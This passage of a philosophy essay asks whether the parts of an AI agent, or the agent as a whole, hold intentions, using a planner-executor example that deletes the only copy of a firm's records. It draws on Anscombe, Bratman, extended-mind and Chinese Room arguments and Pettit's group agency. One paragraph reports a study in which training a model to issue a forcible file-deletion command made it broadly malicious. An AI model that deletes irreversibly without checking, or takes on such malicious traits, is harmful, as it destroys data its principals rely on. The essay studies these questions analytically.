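| "Save $3,000 a month on storage" | Which folders to delete or compress, and how | The executor's |

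The verdict on the deletion changes most clearly in the last row, where the planner wants savings but has no beliefs or desires about deleting folder 7. If the executor picks that folder, the explanation has to come from the executor, and the Reality Requirement allows the intention to be the executor's own.

Suppose the executor is given only the instruction "delete folder 7", and another program has locked the folder. The executor finds that program, closes it and tries again. The planner wanted the folder deleted but had no view about closing the program. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply their condition to whole systems, and a puppet is a system whose every action traces back to someone else's mental states. By that definition, one workaround is enough to show that the executor is not a puppet, but it seems too little to make the deletion the executor's own. Applying the condition to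 one act at a time is a better way to find out who has a particular intention. On that approach, the executor may have intended to close the program while serving only as the planner's instrument for the deletion.

The executor in the last row also needs the inventory to choose among folders. So the arrangement in which the deletion is most clearly the executor's own also gives it both facts it would need to avoid the disaster.

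### The obedient employee

An executor that is allowed to refuse an instruction but carries it out acts both on the planner's instruction and on its own finding that there was no good reason to stop. The Reality Requirement does not settle what to conclude when an explanation involves two minds, which is a problem in ordinary human cases too.

A clerk spends the day shredding exactly the files on her manager's list. She shreds each file partly because the manager wants her to, yet she plainly intends to shred it. The requirement might allow for this, since she also does things the manager has no wishes about, such as eating lunch, and so is not a puppet overall. But it would deny that a servant whose employer dictated every movement has beliefs and desires. Such a servant would still have them, very likely including a desire to leave, so the requirement is too strong as it stands.

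The manager's wish affects what the clerk does only because she understands the list and wants to keep her job, whereas a marionette's strings move it without its understanding or wanting anything. We could therefore repair the requirement by calling a thing a puppet only if someone else's beliefs and desires explain its behaviour without working through any of its own. This gives the right answer for the clerk, but it makes the requirement nearly useless as a test for executors, because we would already have to know whether the executor has beliefs and desires.

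A more practical version keeps the instruction the same and changes the circumstances. The clerk would stop shredding if she found her own employment contract in the pile. An engineer could give the executor a standing rule against permanent deletions and then send "delete folder 7" as before. The ten lines of code would still submit the call, but a language model might stop and report the conflict. Stopping would not prove that the model has desires, but it would show that the planner's wishes don't fully explain what the model does.

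The executor's only answer to "Why?" is that the plan called for it, and the same experiment helps show whether that answer gives a reason or a mere cause. Anscombe sees no sharp line between the two in the case of "because he told me to." The instruction looks like a cause when the executor is the ten lines of code, and more like a reason when the executor would weigh it against a rule and sometimes decide not to follow it.

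### A planner without beliefs

Comparing the planner to a puppeteer, as we have so far, assumes that it has beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are themselves unsure that language models not built into agents have stable enough desires to count as agents. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions into whether they have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. A planner might lack either.

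If it does, the Reality Requirement gives an odd result. The planner can't be a puppeteer, and neither can the firm, which wanted a lower bill and had no wishes about folder 7. So nobody's beliefs and desires about the deletion explain it, and the ten lines of code now meet the requirement even though they haven't changed.

This is not a contradiction, because the requirement is necessary for having beliefs and desires but not sufficient. A tile falling off a roof also meets it. Nothing about the fixed executor's situation, apart from the instruction, affects what it does, whether a person, a language model or a random number generator wrote the instruction. The example suggests that this is the main problem with the executor, rather than its lack of independence from the planner.

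The planner's beliefs and desires still affect whether the deletion carries out another part's intention. A fixed executor is the planner's means of deleting folder 7 if the planner wants it gone, but if the planner wants nothing, neither part intended the deletion.

### Steps whose purpose the executor never learns

Many executors, such as the archive executor, receive a step without its purpose. People often work this way too, like the sailor who leaves the full explanation to the captain. Zhang and Varshney base that example on an account by the philosopher Ben Laurence. On this account, someone suitably placed must know, without having to observe it, what the group is trying to do, and everyone's contribution must make sense in light of that aim.

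Some philosophers go further and hold that a person can act for a reason that only someone else has, by relying on that person's judgement. On either view, not knowing the purpose of a step does not by itself stop a worker from sharing in the larger act. But someone in the arrangement has to know the purpose, and in the archive example that would have to be the planner, because the executor has no other part to rely on.

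Relying on someone who knows the purpose is also different from being their unwitting instrument. A courier who delivers a sealed parcel does not share the sender's plan to harm the person who opens it, and criminal law covers such cases under the doctrine of innocent agency.

It can be hard to tell what a step is for just by watching it. Bierson and Schwenkler, in *What Is the Bearing of Thinking on Doing?*, imagine seeing someone furtively take letters from a neighbour's mailbox. The person may be stealing them, or collecting them while the neighbour is on holiday. The furtiveness suggests theft but doesn't make the act a theft. An executor's calls are often just as ambiguous, because copying a file or deleting a folder can serve many purposes.

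A harmful aim can therefore be absent from every individual step, so a reviewer who examines an executor's calls one at a time may find nothing wrong, even if the executor has concealed nothing. In the archive example, the harm didn't require a harmful aim. Neither the planner nor the executor had both facts, so neither could have intended to destroy the only copy beyond recovery.

If the planner had written "delete folder 7, the only copy of the old customer records", and the executor had done so, the executor would have destroyed the records knowingly. By the gardener test, it probably still would not have been aiming to destroy them, since it would have deleted a duplicate just as readily. But it could no longer answer Anscombe's question by saying that it did not know it was destroying them.

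## Is the agent the language model, or the system or character built around it?

In many agents, the planner and the executor are the same language model, which the runtime calls with different prompts. Anyone who asks which of them has the intention is assuming that they are two things.

Suppose the archive agent works this way, with one model writing "delete folder 7" in its first call and issuing the deletion in its second. It seems natural to say that one agent planned the deletion and then carried it out, like a person who writes a shopping list and then goes to the shop, except that the person remembers why eggs are on the list. In its second call, the model has only what it learned in training and the text that the runtime gives it, so those three words are all it has about the task.

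Besides the planner and the executor, the agent could be the model, the model together with its memory and runtime, a single conversation, or the character that the model produces in that conversation.

### What the model controls and what the runtime controls

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent as a learned core joined to an engineered runtime. The core is the trained model, which produces text such as plans and requests for tools. The runtime contains everything else that controls the task, from the stored state to the rules for retrying. The "Cartesian cut" is the boundary between the core and the runtime. The name alludes to Descartes's division of mind from body, but the paper makes no claim about minds.

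Only text and structured commands pass between the model and the runtime. If the archive agent's runtime has a rule to call the planner again after an error, the model can take account of that rule only if the runtime writes it into the prompt. This is true however the developers trained the model, because the division between model and runtime concerns how the agent runs.

Nervous systems also divide their work. For example, circuits in the spinal cord control muscles without information about where the animal is going. But the parts of a nervous system exchange a great many signals continuously, while the parts of an agent have to communicate through words or commands. As a result, small changes to the format of a prompt or a stored note can change what an agent does, even when the task stays the same.

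The paper compares three designs, which place control differently.

| Design | Where control is | How it would handle the storage bill | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded service | Mostly with people and fixed rules | The model suggests deletions and a manager decides | People may follow bad advice too readily |
| Cartesian agent | Divided between the model and the runtime | The model plans and issues calls; the runtime decides when to retry or stop | Sensitivity to formatting, and errors that build up over long tasks |
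| Integrated agent | Mostly in the model | The model also decides what to remember, when to retry and when to stop | Harder to constrain or inspect |

These differences matter for intention because, on Bratman's account, an intention has to last and guide later choices. In a bounded service, the manager who accepts the suggestion has such an intention. In a Cartesian agent, the model can maintain and follow one only with the runtime's help. It would be much more plausible to say that an integrated agent's model is committed to the goal by itself.

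*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* also predicts that agents will become more integrated. When developers train models on long sequences of tool use and reward the outcomes, the models learn rules for stopping and recovering that engineers used to write into the runtime. Companies may also sell the model and runtime as one product, so that users see a single agent even though the boundary between the two remains. Two agents with the same parts may therefore need different answers about where their intentions are.

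### A model with a memory

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute beliefs and desires to language agents, their term for the combination of a model, a memory and the program that runs them. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. It had 25 characters, according to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides from Sorbonne Université.

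Each character has its own file of memories, written as English sentences. The program uses one language model (GPT-3.5, now very old) to rate how important each memory is, draw general conclusions from the memories, and plan the character's day. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That character went round the town inviting everyone, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

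Smallville gives a good reason not to identify the agent with the model. The same model ran every character, so if the model were the agent, it would have been planning a party that it had also not yet heard about. There is no contradiction if each character is a separate agent with its own memory.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these agents have beliefs and desires on most of the leading theories:

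- **Representational theories** hold that a belief or desire is an internal item that has a meaning, has effects, and behaves roughly as everyday psychology would lead one to expect. A sentence in the memory file has a meaning, and the agent acts on it.
- **Dispositional theories** hold that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner was disposed to act in ways that would produce a party.
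- **Interpretationist theories**, such as Dennett's, hold that an agent has the beliefs and desires that make good sense of its behaviour. Without the goal of holding a party, the character's many conversations that day would have had little in common.

Some dispositional theories also require conscious experience. If language agents have none, those theories would make them borderline believers at best.

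The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on a single theory of mind, so a critic has to reject several theories or propose a further condition. But it is less clear that a goal in a memory file is the agent's own desire. The archive agent's memory contains the sentence "cut the storage bill by 30%". An employee's inbox might contain the same sentence, sent by her manager. The sentence would have a meaning and affect what she does even if she didn't care about the bill and only wanted to keep her job.

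One could similarly say that the archive agent has a standing desire to follow instructions, which comes from the model's training, and that the sentence in memory only supplies the instruction. This account usually predicts the same behaviour as the one on which the sentence is the desire, but the two differ when the agent refuses. If the firm changed the stored goal to "delete our competitor's records" and the agent declined, the explanation would have to include something outside the memory file. A model that refuses some goals is therefore more like the employee than like a machine that takes on whatever desire someone types into it.

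Storing a goal also doesn't guarantee that an agent will pursue it steadily. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language agents inherit their models' faults, such as inventing facts and yielding to manipulative prompts, even when engineers add an external memory. They conclude that we should not treat such systems as normal agents with coherent goals. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also deny that today's models are agents by themselves, but think a suitable architecture of memory and planning around a model might be one.

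### Stored notes as part of a mind

The best-known argument for counting a text file as part of what has the belief is in "The Extended Mind" (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes there too.

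Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did too, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. Under their parity principle, if we would count a process as part of thinking when it happened in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

Clark and Chalmers don't extend this claim to every book a person owns. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds in it without checking. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, though they are unsure whether this last condition is necessary.

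The archive agent's memory meets these standards fairly well. The runtime supplies the goal whenever it calls the planner, and the planner relies on it without checking its source. The memory fails only the doubtful condition, past acceptance, because the firm wrote the goal and the planner never accepted it. If the memory is part of the agent, the planner's forgetting its plan between calls is no longer an objection, since Otto also forgets the address in his notebook.

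But Otto would still have a mind if he lost the notebook. The parity argument shows how something that already has beliefs might have some of them outside its head, but it leaves open whether the archive agent has a mind to extend. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that agents of this kind keep much more than notes outside the model. The external parts include the memory, part of action selection, and the connection to the world.

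In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) compare a bare language model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and gives himself instructions through notes and photographs. The notes help him regain agency that he lost to amnesia. We would need some other reason to think that a language model had any agency to restore.

### Why an agent might still lack desires

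The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2024) accepts that many language agents are agents but doubts that they have desires. On his account, as Sorbonne Université's slides present it, something is an agent if its sensitivity to instrumental value can explain what it produces. Something has this sensitivity if it changes in response to information about its goals in ways that make it more likely to reach them over several steps. A program that only sorts photographs fails this test, as does a system that reaches its goal only because its designers worked out every move in advance.

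Butlin considers a basic chatbot a borderline case of agency. A chatbot trained with human feedback counts as an agent, with some reservations, because the training teaches it to choose words that lead to good answers. The Smallville characters count because their memories and stored goals help them select useful actions. The clearest case is Reflexion, which evaluates its own attempts and uses what it learns in later ones.

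By this test, the archive agent's status depends partly on whether the runtime lets the planner find another way to save money after a failure, such as the locked folder.

To show that desire takes more, Butlin uses an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. The state combines with his beliefs to produce action, as a desire would, but it has no connection to anything else he cares about. Most people would hesitate to say he has any reason to turn on radios.

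Butlin proposes two further conditions for desire. First, the agent must select its actions through practical reasoning, a process that counts as successful if the actions serve the agent's goals. Developers first train a language model to predict text, so it is an open question whether the model has also learned to reason about what to do or mostly imitates people who do. Second, the agent must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. For example, a person who wants to be rich but never to work will probably get frustrated, and one of the desires may fade. The Smallville characters fail this condition because their designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories.

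The archive agent resembles Radioman in this respect. It has the goal of cutting the bill, and nothing connects this goal to keeping customers happy or obeying the law on records, which are among a firm's reasons for storing data. Shea similarly argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents characteristically have mechanisms for making their representations coherent. The archive agent lacks such a mechanism, which might have brought together the two facts about folder 7.

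It is debatable whether the second condition is necessary for desire or only typical of human desires. If a blow to the head gave someone an intense wish to learn the cello, they would surely want to learn it, even though no process that promotes coherence produced the wish. Butlin could reply that this person's other desires would soon start to adjust to the new one, and that Radioman's never do.

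Even if Butlin is right, the archive agent might have intentions. People often intend to do things they don't desire in this rich sense, as an accountant may intend to finish a tax return that means nothing to her. Bratman's account requires her to organise her later choices around finishing it. Butlin's conditions matter more for his disagreement with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini about whether an AI agent's life can go well or badly.

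### The case that a language model is not an agent

Barandiaran and Almendros think language models are not even agents. They admit this is hard to show if thinking is just information processing. They start instead from theories that base the mind in the activity of a living body, and use three conditions for autonomous agency that a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets.

The first is individuality. The bacterium continually produces its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. The second is normativity, meaning that the system generates its own standards of success. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of what it needs to keep existing. The third, which they call interactional asymmetry, is that the system itself must be the source of its exchanges with its surroundings. The bacterium meets this condition when it swims to the sugar,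 but a grain of sand carried there by a current does not.

On individuality, people build and maintain the language model, and it would be no worse off if nobody ever ran it. It is also unclear what counts as the model, which could be the text being processed, the fixed set of operations that process it, or the hardware. On normativity, the model's standards come from a training procedure that other people designed. The result for the third condition is less clear, because a prompt sets the model going, but the model's output becomes part of its next input and so partly shapes what it will respond to. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and interaction with other agents bring a system closer to being the source of what it does.

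They therefore distinguish operations, which machines carry out and whose purpose comes from outside, from actions, whose purpose comes from the agent. A "task" can be either, depending on who does it. In these terms, deleting folder 7 is a task, and when the archive agent does it, it is only an operation.

Part of their evidence is the claim that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone asks it to check, but models trained to reason at length now often correct themselves partway through an answer. Their main argument doesn't depend on this evidence, because a model could correct every mistake and still have nothing at stake.

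The main question is whether an agent must have something at stake. If the archive agent had to pay for its own servers, and the firm would shut it down if the storage bill stayed above $7,000, its survival would depend on cutting the bill, which it doesn't now. The agent would still not produce its own parts as a cell does, and Barandiaran and Almendros would probably say that the firm, not the agent, had created the need. Yet it would plan and act exactly as an agent with the same instructions but no threat of shutdown might. Their conditions therefore add little for someone trying to predict whether the folder will be deleted, but they matter more to someone who thinks that only a being with needs of its own can really do anything.

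### Conversations, models and machines

If a language model can be part of an agent, how many agents does it help make up? Millions of people may use the same model at once, and the archive agent calls it separately for each role.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users are talking to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has these if an observer can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it really does.

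*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates that Chalmers considers for the thing we talk to. One is the model, meaning the mathematical function its trained parameters define. But a function is abstract, it stays the same during a conversation while the thing we talk to changes, and the same model behaves very differently in different conversations. Another candidate is the physical machine. But a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once.

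A better candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. This definition causes a problem when a service switches models during a conversation, for example by sending a difficult question to a model that reasons for longer. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, which can continue through a change of model because it is a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation's context from the one before.

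The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) thinks that nothing persists through a conversation in the way that users imagine. Keeling and Street (2026) quote his argument at length in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. He argues that each step is processed separately, so ten exchanges may involve ten copies of a model in ten data centres, and only a written record connects them. Similarly, when a patient's doctor retires, the new doctor may have read all the notes but is still a different person.

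If Birch is right, the archive agent's planner has no lasting commitment, because nothing that could be committed lasts from one call to the next. At most, there might be a brief intention within each call.

Keeling and Street reply that two copies of a model are much more alike than two doctors. If the new doctor had exactly the same memories and dispositions as the old one, the old doctor's mental life could plausibly be said to continue in the new one. This reply is weaker when different models handle different steps.

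Beckmann and Butlin think Birch also underestimates the connections between the steps. As a model processes each word fragment, it stores lists of numbers that it uses when processing later fragments. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction after the 101st fragment draws on about 64,000 of these connections, each carrying 128 numbers.

Some of the information in a language model's internal activations resembles an intention. Researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". An internal representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and it then influenced the words that led up to "rabbit". If a different model had taken over after Claude wrote "His hunger", it would have received those words but not the plan, and it might have ended the line with "habit".

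Beckmann and Butlin conclude that changing the model creates a new mind, even within the same conversation, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. When the same model moves to a new server, that server usually recomputes the stored numbers from the transcript. The results are almost identical, so they restore the plan for "rabbit".

This last point partly supports Birch, since the written record can be all that passes from one server to another. But the record is enough because the same model turns the same text back into the same internal states, whereas a new doctor couldn't recreate the previous doctor's mental states from a patient's notes.

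However, modular agents often change the text. Codex, for example, condenses a long history. The model then computes its internal states from different text, and a plan it never wrote down may be lost. This makes the case that the same virtual instance continues much weaker. A thread could survive more easily, as long as the shortened text keeps enough of the context.

### The character in the conversation

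Keeling and Street locate the mind in the character that a model produces when it talks to someone. They argue that a character can have beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these belong to a pattern in the conversation rather than to the machinery behind it. They rely on a version of Dennett's view that a pattern is real if describing it lets us predict events much more efficiently than listing every physical detail would.

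They first consider a case where the argument fails. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, a game in which players act out characters. Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard who annoys her. Callum can predict what Roberta will say next by thinking about what the queen wants. But he could do just as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants an enjoyable game and knows what the queen is like. Thinking about Roberta also works when she stops playing to argue about the rules. The two players' minds explain everything, so there is no need to count the queen and the bard as two more.

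Keeling and Street deny that the model behind a chatbot is related to the chatbot's character as Roberta is to the queen. They cite early evidence from Anthropic researchers that, outside dialogues between a user and an assistant, even fully trained models produce text that makes no psychological sense. If the model has no coherent aims of its own, one can't explain the character as something the model is pretending to be.

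Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and see who is right. This is a reason to doubt that the chatbot's character exists only in the user's imagination. Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*, has a character only in the man's imagination, so nothing could show which of two people was right about what Wilson would do.

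The argument gives a good reason to take characters seriously if one already accepts Dennett's approach, which Keeling and Street assume rather than defend. But it doesn't show that every character is a mind. If a user tells a model "you are a pirate" and it starts talking like one, the instruction explains the behaviour well enough. A prompt that suddenly changes how a model behaves may replace one character with another.

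The archive executor may be more like the pirate. To predict what it will do, it is almost enough to know that it carries out the instruction it receives. The planner has to choose among ways of saving money, so thinking about its aims is more useful. Keeling and Street allow another language model to take the user's place in the conversation, so an agent's parts could have characters even if no person were talking to them.

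Research on the inner workings of models suggests that some characters also recur across conversations. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that forcibly deletes files. The model then became malicious in general. When asked whom it would invite to dinner, for example, it chose Hitler. Other studies traced such changes to directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to traits. Researchers could strengthen or weaken the behaviour by adding or subtracting activity along these directions.

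This evidence leads Beckmann and Butlin to take two other views seriously, alongside the virtual instance view. The individual could be a particular persona in one conversation, or a persona of the model wherever it appears.

The deletion experiment is a reason to distinguish traits from intentions. If a company trained the archive agent's model to be careless with files, the change would probably affect both the planner and the executor, because they share trained parameters. But an intention to delete folder 7 depends on text about folder 7, which only some calls receive. So the persona could be careless in every conversation but have this intention in only one. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) makes a related distinction about whose welfare might count: two systems can have the same "functional self" and still be two subjects.

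Douglas and colleagues (2026), cited in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, found that presenting a model with different ideas of what it is can influence both its behaviour and its reports about itself. An executor told in its prompt that it is part of a larger agent might therefore behave differently from one told that it is an independent assistant. A model's statement that it is, say, a single conversation is also poor evidence about how many agents there are, because a different prompt might have produced a different statement.

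### The same weights with separate contexts

The archive agent's planner and executor can share all their weights (the trained parameters) while each receives its own text. The views then differ on how many agents there are and whether any of them has both facts about folder 7.

| What the agent is | How many there are | Does any agent have both facts? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | One | Yes, but never in the same call |
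| A virtual instance | At least two | No |
| A thread | Two | No |
| A character in one conversation | Two at most, since the executor's may be too simple to count | No |
| A persona across conversations | One, if both roles have the same persona | Yes, but never in the same call |
| The model with its memory and runtime | One | Not in a lasting way, because the memory stores neither |

If the model is one agent that has both facts, as in the first row, then it knew that folder 7 was the only copy and that deletion was permanent, and it deleted the folder anyway. In a person this would be reckless or malicious. But the same model might have objected at once if both facts had been in a single prompt, and if so, the deletion was not much like recklessness. Treating the agent as a single persona has the same problem. Treating the two contexts as having separate beliefs better predicts what will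 happen to the folder.

Knowing that the planner and executor use the same model is more useful for other purposes, such as predicting which flaws they share. An engineer who finds that the executor ignores warnings has a reason to check whether the planner does too. She would have less reason if the two roles used models from different companies.

The number of agents can also change even if the model doesn't. The archive runtime passes the executor only "delete folder 7", which is too little for the executor to count as taking over the planner's context. If the runtime passed on everything the planner had read and written, then on Chalmers's view a single thread would plan the deletion and carry it out, even if the executor were another company's model. Beckmann and Butlin would count two minds in that case. Either way, the executor would have the inventory and the notice in its context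 before it acted, and it might well not delete the folder.

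## Can the whole system intend what none of its parts intends?

No single part of the archive agent could have intended to cut the storage bill by permanently deleting folder 7. The planner's input did not include the fact that deletion was permanent, and the executor's did not include the bill. If anything intended the deletion under that description, it was the whole system.

Wholes often have properties that their parts lack. A bicycle can carry a rider to work, though none of its parts can do so alone. It is less obvious that a whole can intend something that none of its parts intends. The best-known argument on the subject is about understanding rather than intention, but it raises the same problem.

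### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape. People outside pass in Chinese stories and questions about them. He follows the rules and passes out symbols that, unknown to him, answer the questions as well as a native speaker would. He has done everything a computer running a story-understanding program does, yet he understands none of the stories. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

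According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes this as the charge that Searle's example makes us focus on the wrong agent. The runtime is the part of the archive agent most like the man, since it handles both crucial sentences without interpreting either. Its lack of understanding is little evidence about the rest of the system.

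Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The system would then be just part of him. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle thinks the system couldn't either.

This last step is doubtful, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. Suppose someone who has never learned chess memorises a chess program and works out its moves by hand. You could predict his next move better from what is good for his side than from what he thinks of the position. One could say that the program he has memorised is a chess player, although he is not.

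Searle considers a similar idea, that the man contains one subsystem that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He replies that the two are not remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. The only reason for crediting the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that its answers would fool a native speaker. Whether that is a good enough reason is the point in dispute, and Dennett, unlike Searle, would say that successful prediction is enough.

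Searle's argument applies to the parts as much as to the whole. The planner also runs a program, so if he is right, it understands nothing, and there is probably no intention anywhere in the archive agent. For someone who rejects his conclusion, the systems reply is useful, but it shows only that we can't conclude the system has no intention just because none of its parts has one.

### Explaining a person and explaining a brain

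If a woman snatches her hand from a hot stove and someone asks why, "because it hurt" is a good answer. It explains what she did by what she felt. A physiologist could also describe the signals that travelled along her nerves and made her muscles contract. Pain does not appear in that description, because no nerve is in pain. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett called the first kind of explanation personal and the second sub-personal.

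Saying that the archive agent deleted the folder to cut the bill is like giving a personal explanation, while saying that the runtime copied a line of text from one call into another is like giving a sub-personal one. If the comparison holds, asking which part had the intention is a mistake, like asking which nerve was in pain.

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker made the broader complaint that scientists commit a fallacy when they write that a brain, or a region of it, believes, decides or interprets something. They called it the mereological fallacy, after the study of parts and wholes. They argued that our grounds for saying someone has decided something are how that person behaves, and a brain region doesn't behave in any such way. Dennett agreed that crediting brain parts with full beliefs would be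 a mistake, but defended crediting them with simpler, weaker versions because this had helped scientists explain how brains work.

The charge applies well to an executor made of ten lines of code, but less well to the planner. An engineer could take the planner out of the system and ask it in English how to reduce a storage bill, and it would answer. The same model may also be sold as a chatbot. An accountant is part of a firm and has intentions, so a brain region must be disqualified by something other than being a part. Bennett and Hacker could say that a language model is too unlike a living human being for words like "decides" to apply to it, but that objection would apply equally to the whole system.

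### Stimulating an intention

Some experiments do seem to find intentions in particular parts of the brain. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues electrically stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery (*Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, 2009). Stimulating the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave patients a strong intention and desire to move the hand, arm or foot on the opposite side of the body. Stimulating the same region on the left made them intend to move their lips and talk. *Discover* reports that when a 76-year-old man was asked whether he had moved, he said he hadn't but had felt a desire to roll his tongue.

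With a stronger current in these areas, patients believed they had moved, although recordings showed no muscle activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients' mouths and limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved. So a feeling of intention and a movement can each occur without the other.

Even if stimulating the parietal cortex produces an intention, the intention may be somewhere else, just as a button by the front door can ring a bell in the kitchen. *Free will debates* notes that people may become aware of an intention through the parietal cortex even if the brain forms it elsewhere, and that the researchers did not test whether patients could tell a stimulated intention from one of their own. The Psychologist points out that earlier experiments had also produced an urge to move by stimulating a frontal area, the supplementary motor cortex. According to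 *Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing*, researchers have found processing related to intentions across networks in the frontal, parietal and even temporal lobes.

The premotor cortex, too, is involved in more than movement. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness of voluntary actions* (2020), researchers stimulated either that region or an area that processes touch while patients were moving a hand on purpose. The hand stopped in both cases, but only premotor stimulation left patients unaware that it had stopped.

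Desmurget and colleagues also produced a very thin kind of intention. The man who wanted to roll his tongue had no reason to do it, and nothing suggests that the desire shaped his later plans. On Bratman's account, it was an urge rather than an intention.

The man reported the desire, and we don't need to say that his parietal cortex had one. We can therefore follow Bennett and Hacker's rule and still learn which parts of a brain contribute to an intention. The same is true of an AI agent. If an engineer inserts "delete folder 7" into the planner's output and the agent deletes the folder, she has learned that the planner's output affects what the agent does, but not that the intention is in the planner.

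### Three modules and a vote

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes cases in which a group reaches a conclusion that most of its members reject. Its first example is a court with three judges, but the structure also applies to software.

Suppose the firm replaces the archive agent's planner with three modules. The agent's rule is to delete a folder if and only if it is unused and company policy permits deletion. Each module judges both conditions and draws the conclusion that follows from its own judgements.

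| Module | Is the folder unused? | Is deletion permitted? | Delete it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The bottom row is inconsistent with the firm's rule, although every module is consistent with it. Two of the three modules accept each premise, but only module C accepts both.

The runtime needs a procedure for turning these votes into a decision. Under what Pettit calls a conclusion-centred procedure, it counts the votes in the last column and keeps the folder. Under a premise-centred procedure, it counts the votes on the premises, applies the rule and deletes the folder. It could also accept the vote against deletion and reverse one of the premises, for example by recording that the folder is in use.

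If the runtime records the majority view in every column, its records contradict each other. If it keeps them consistent, it has to record at least one view that most of the modules reject. For example, deleting the folder goes against A and B, and recording the folder as in use goes against A and C. This is the discursive dilemma, in which a group can follow the majority of its members on every issue or guarantee that its own views are consistent, but not both.

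*Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012) credits Christian List and Pettit with generalising the dilemma beyond majority voting in a 2002 paper. They proved that no procedure can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it must work for any combination of consistent individual views, count all members equally, and settle every proposition in the same way, using only the members' views on that proposition.

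A higher threshold would prevent the conflict in this example. If a share *m* of the modules accepts each of two premises, at least 2*m* − 1 of them must accept both. When *m* is two thirds, as few as one third may accept both. To guarantee a majority for the conclusion, *m* has to exceed three quarters, which for three modules means all of them. But a system that required unanimity would often reach no view.

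Pettit also describes a case where every member rejects the conclusion, in which workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. In the firm's version, the rule would have a third condition, that the saving is worth the effort. Modules A and B vote that it is, and C votes that it isn't. Each premise still has two votes out of three, but each module now rejects one premise and therefore opposes deletion. The premise-centred runtime deletes the folder anyway, so the system has decided to do something that none of its modules favours.

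Most AI agents don't put their decisions to a vote, but Pettit notes that a similar conflict can develop over time. Suppose an agent records on Monday that folder 7 is unused and on Tuesday that policy permits deleting unused folders. On Thursday, the runtime prompts the model to decide whether to delete folder 7. The model would answer no without the earlier records, but it answers yes when given them and an instruction to be consistent. The memory and the runtime have then led the system to a different view from the one its only model would have reached afresh.

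### What makes a group an agent

A group that reaches a surprising verdict once is not necessarily an agent. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit set three basic conditions for agency. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. Their example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. An agent must also be reasonably rational, which means that its representations should respond to evidence, its attitudes should fit together, and its actions should follow from them. List (2021) holds that some organised collectives, such as corporations, courts and states, can function as goal-directed agents.

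The archive agent meets some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition | How the archive agent meets it |
| --- | --- |
| Represents how things are | The inventory and the deletion notice do this, but in different parts |
| Specifies how things should be | The memory stores the target for the bill |
| Acts when the two don't match | The executor makes the call, but the system tries another way only if the runtime calls the planner again |
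| Responds to evidence | It can do so if new bills and error messages reach the planner |
| Has attitudes that fit together | The two facts about folder 7 don't conflict, but no part combines them |

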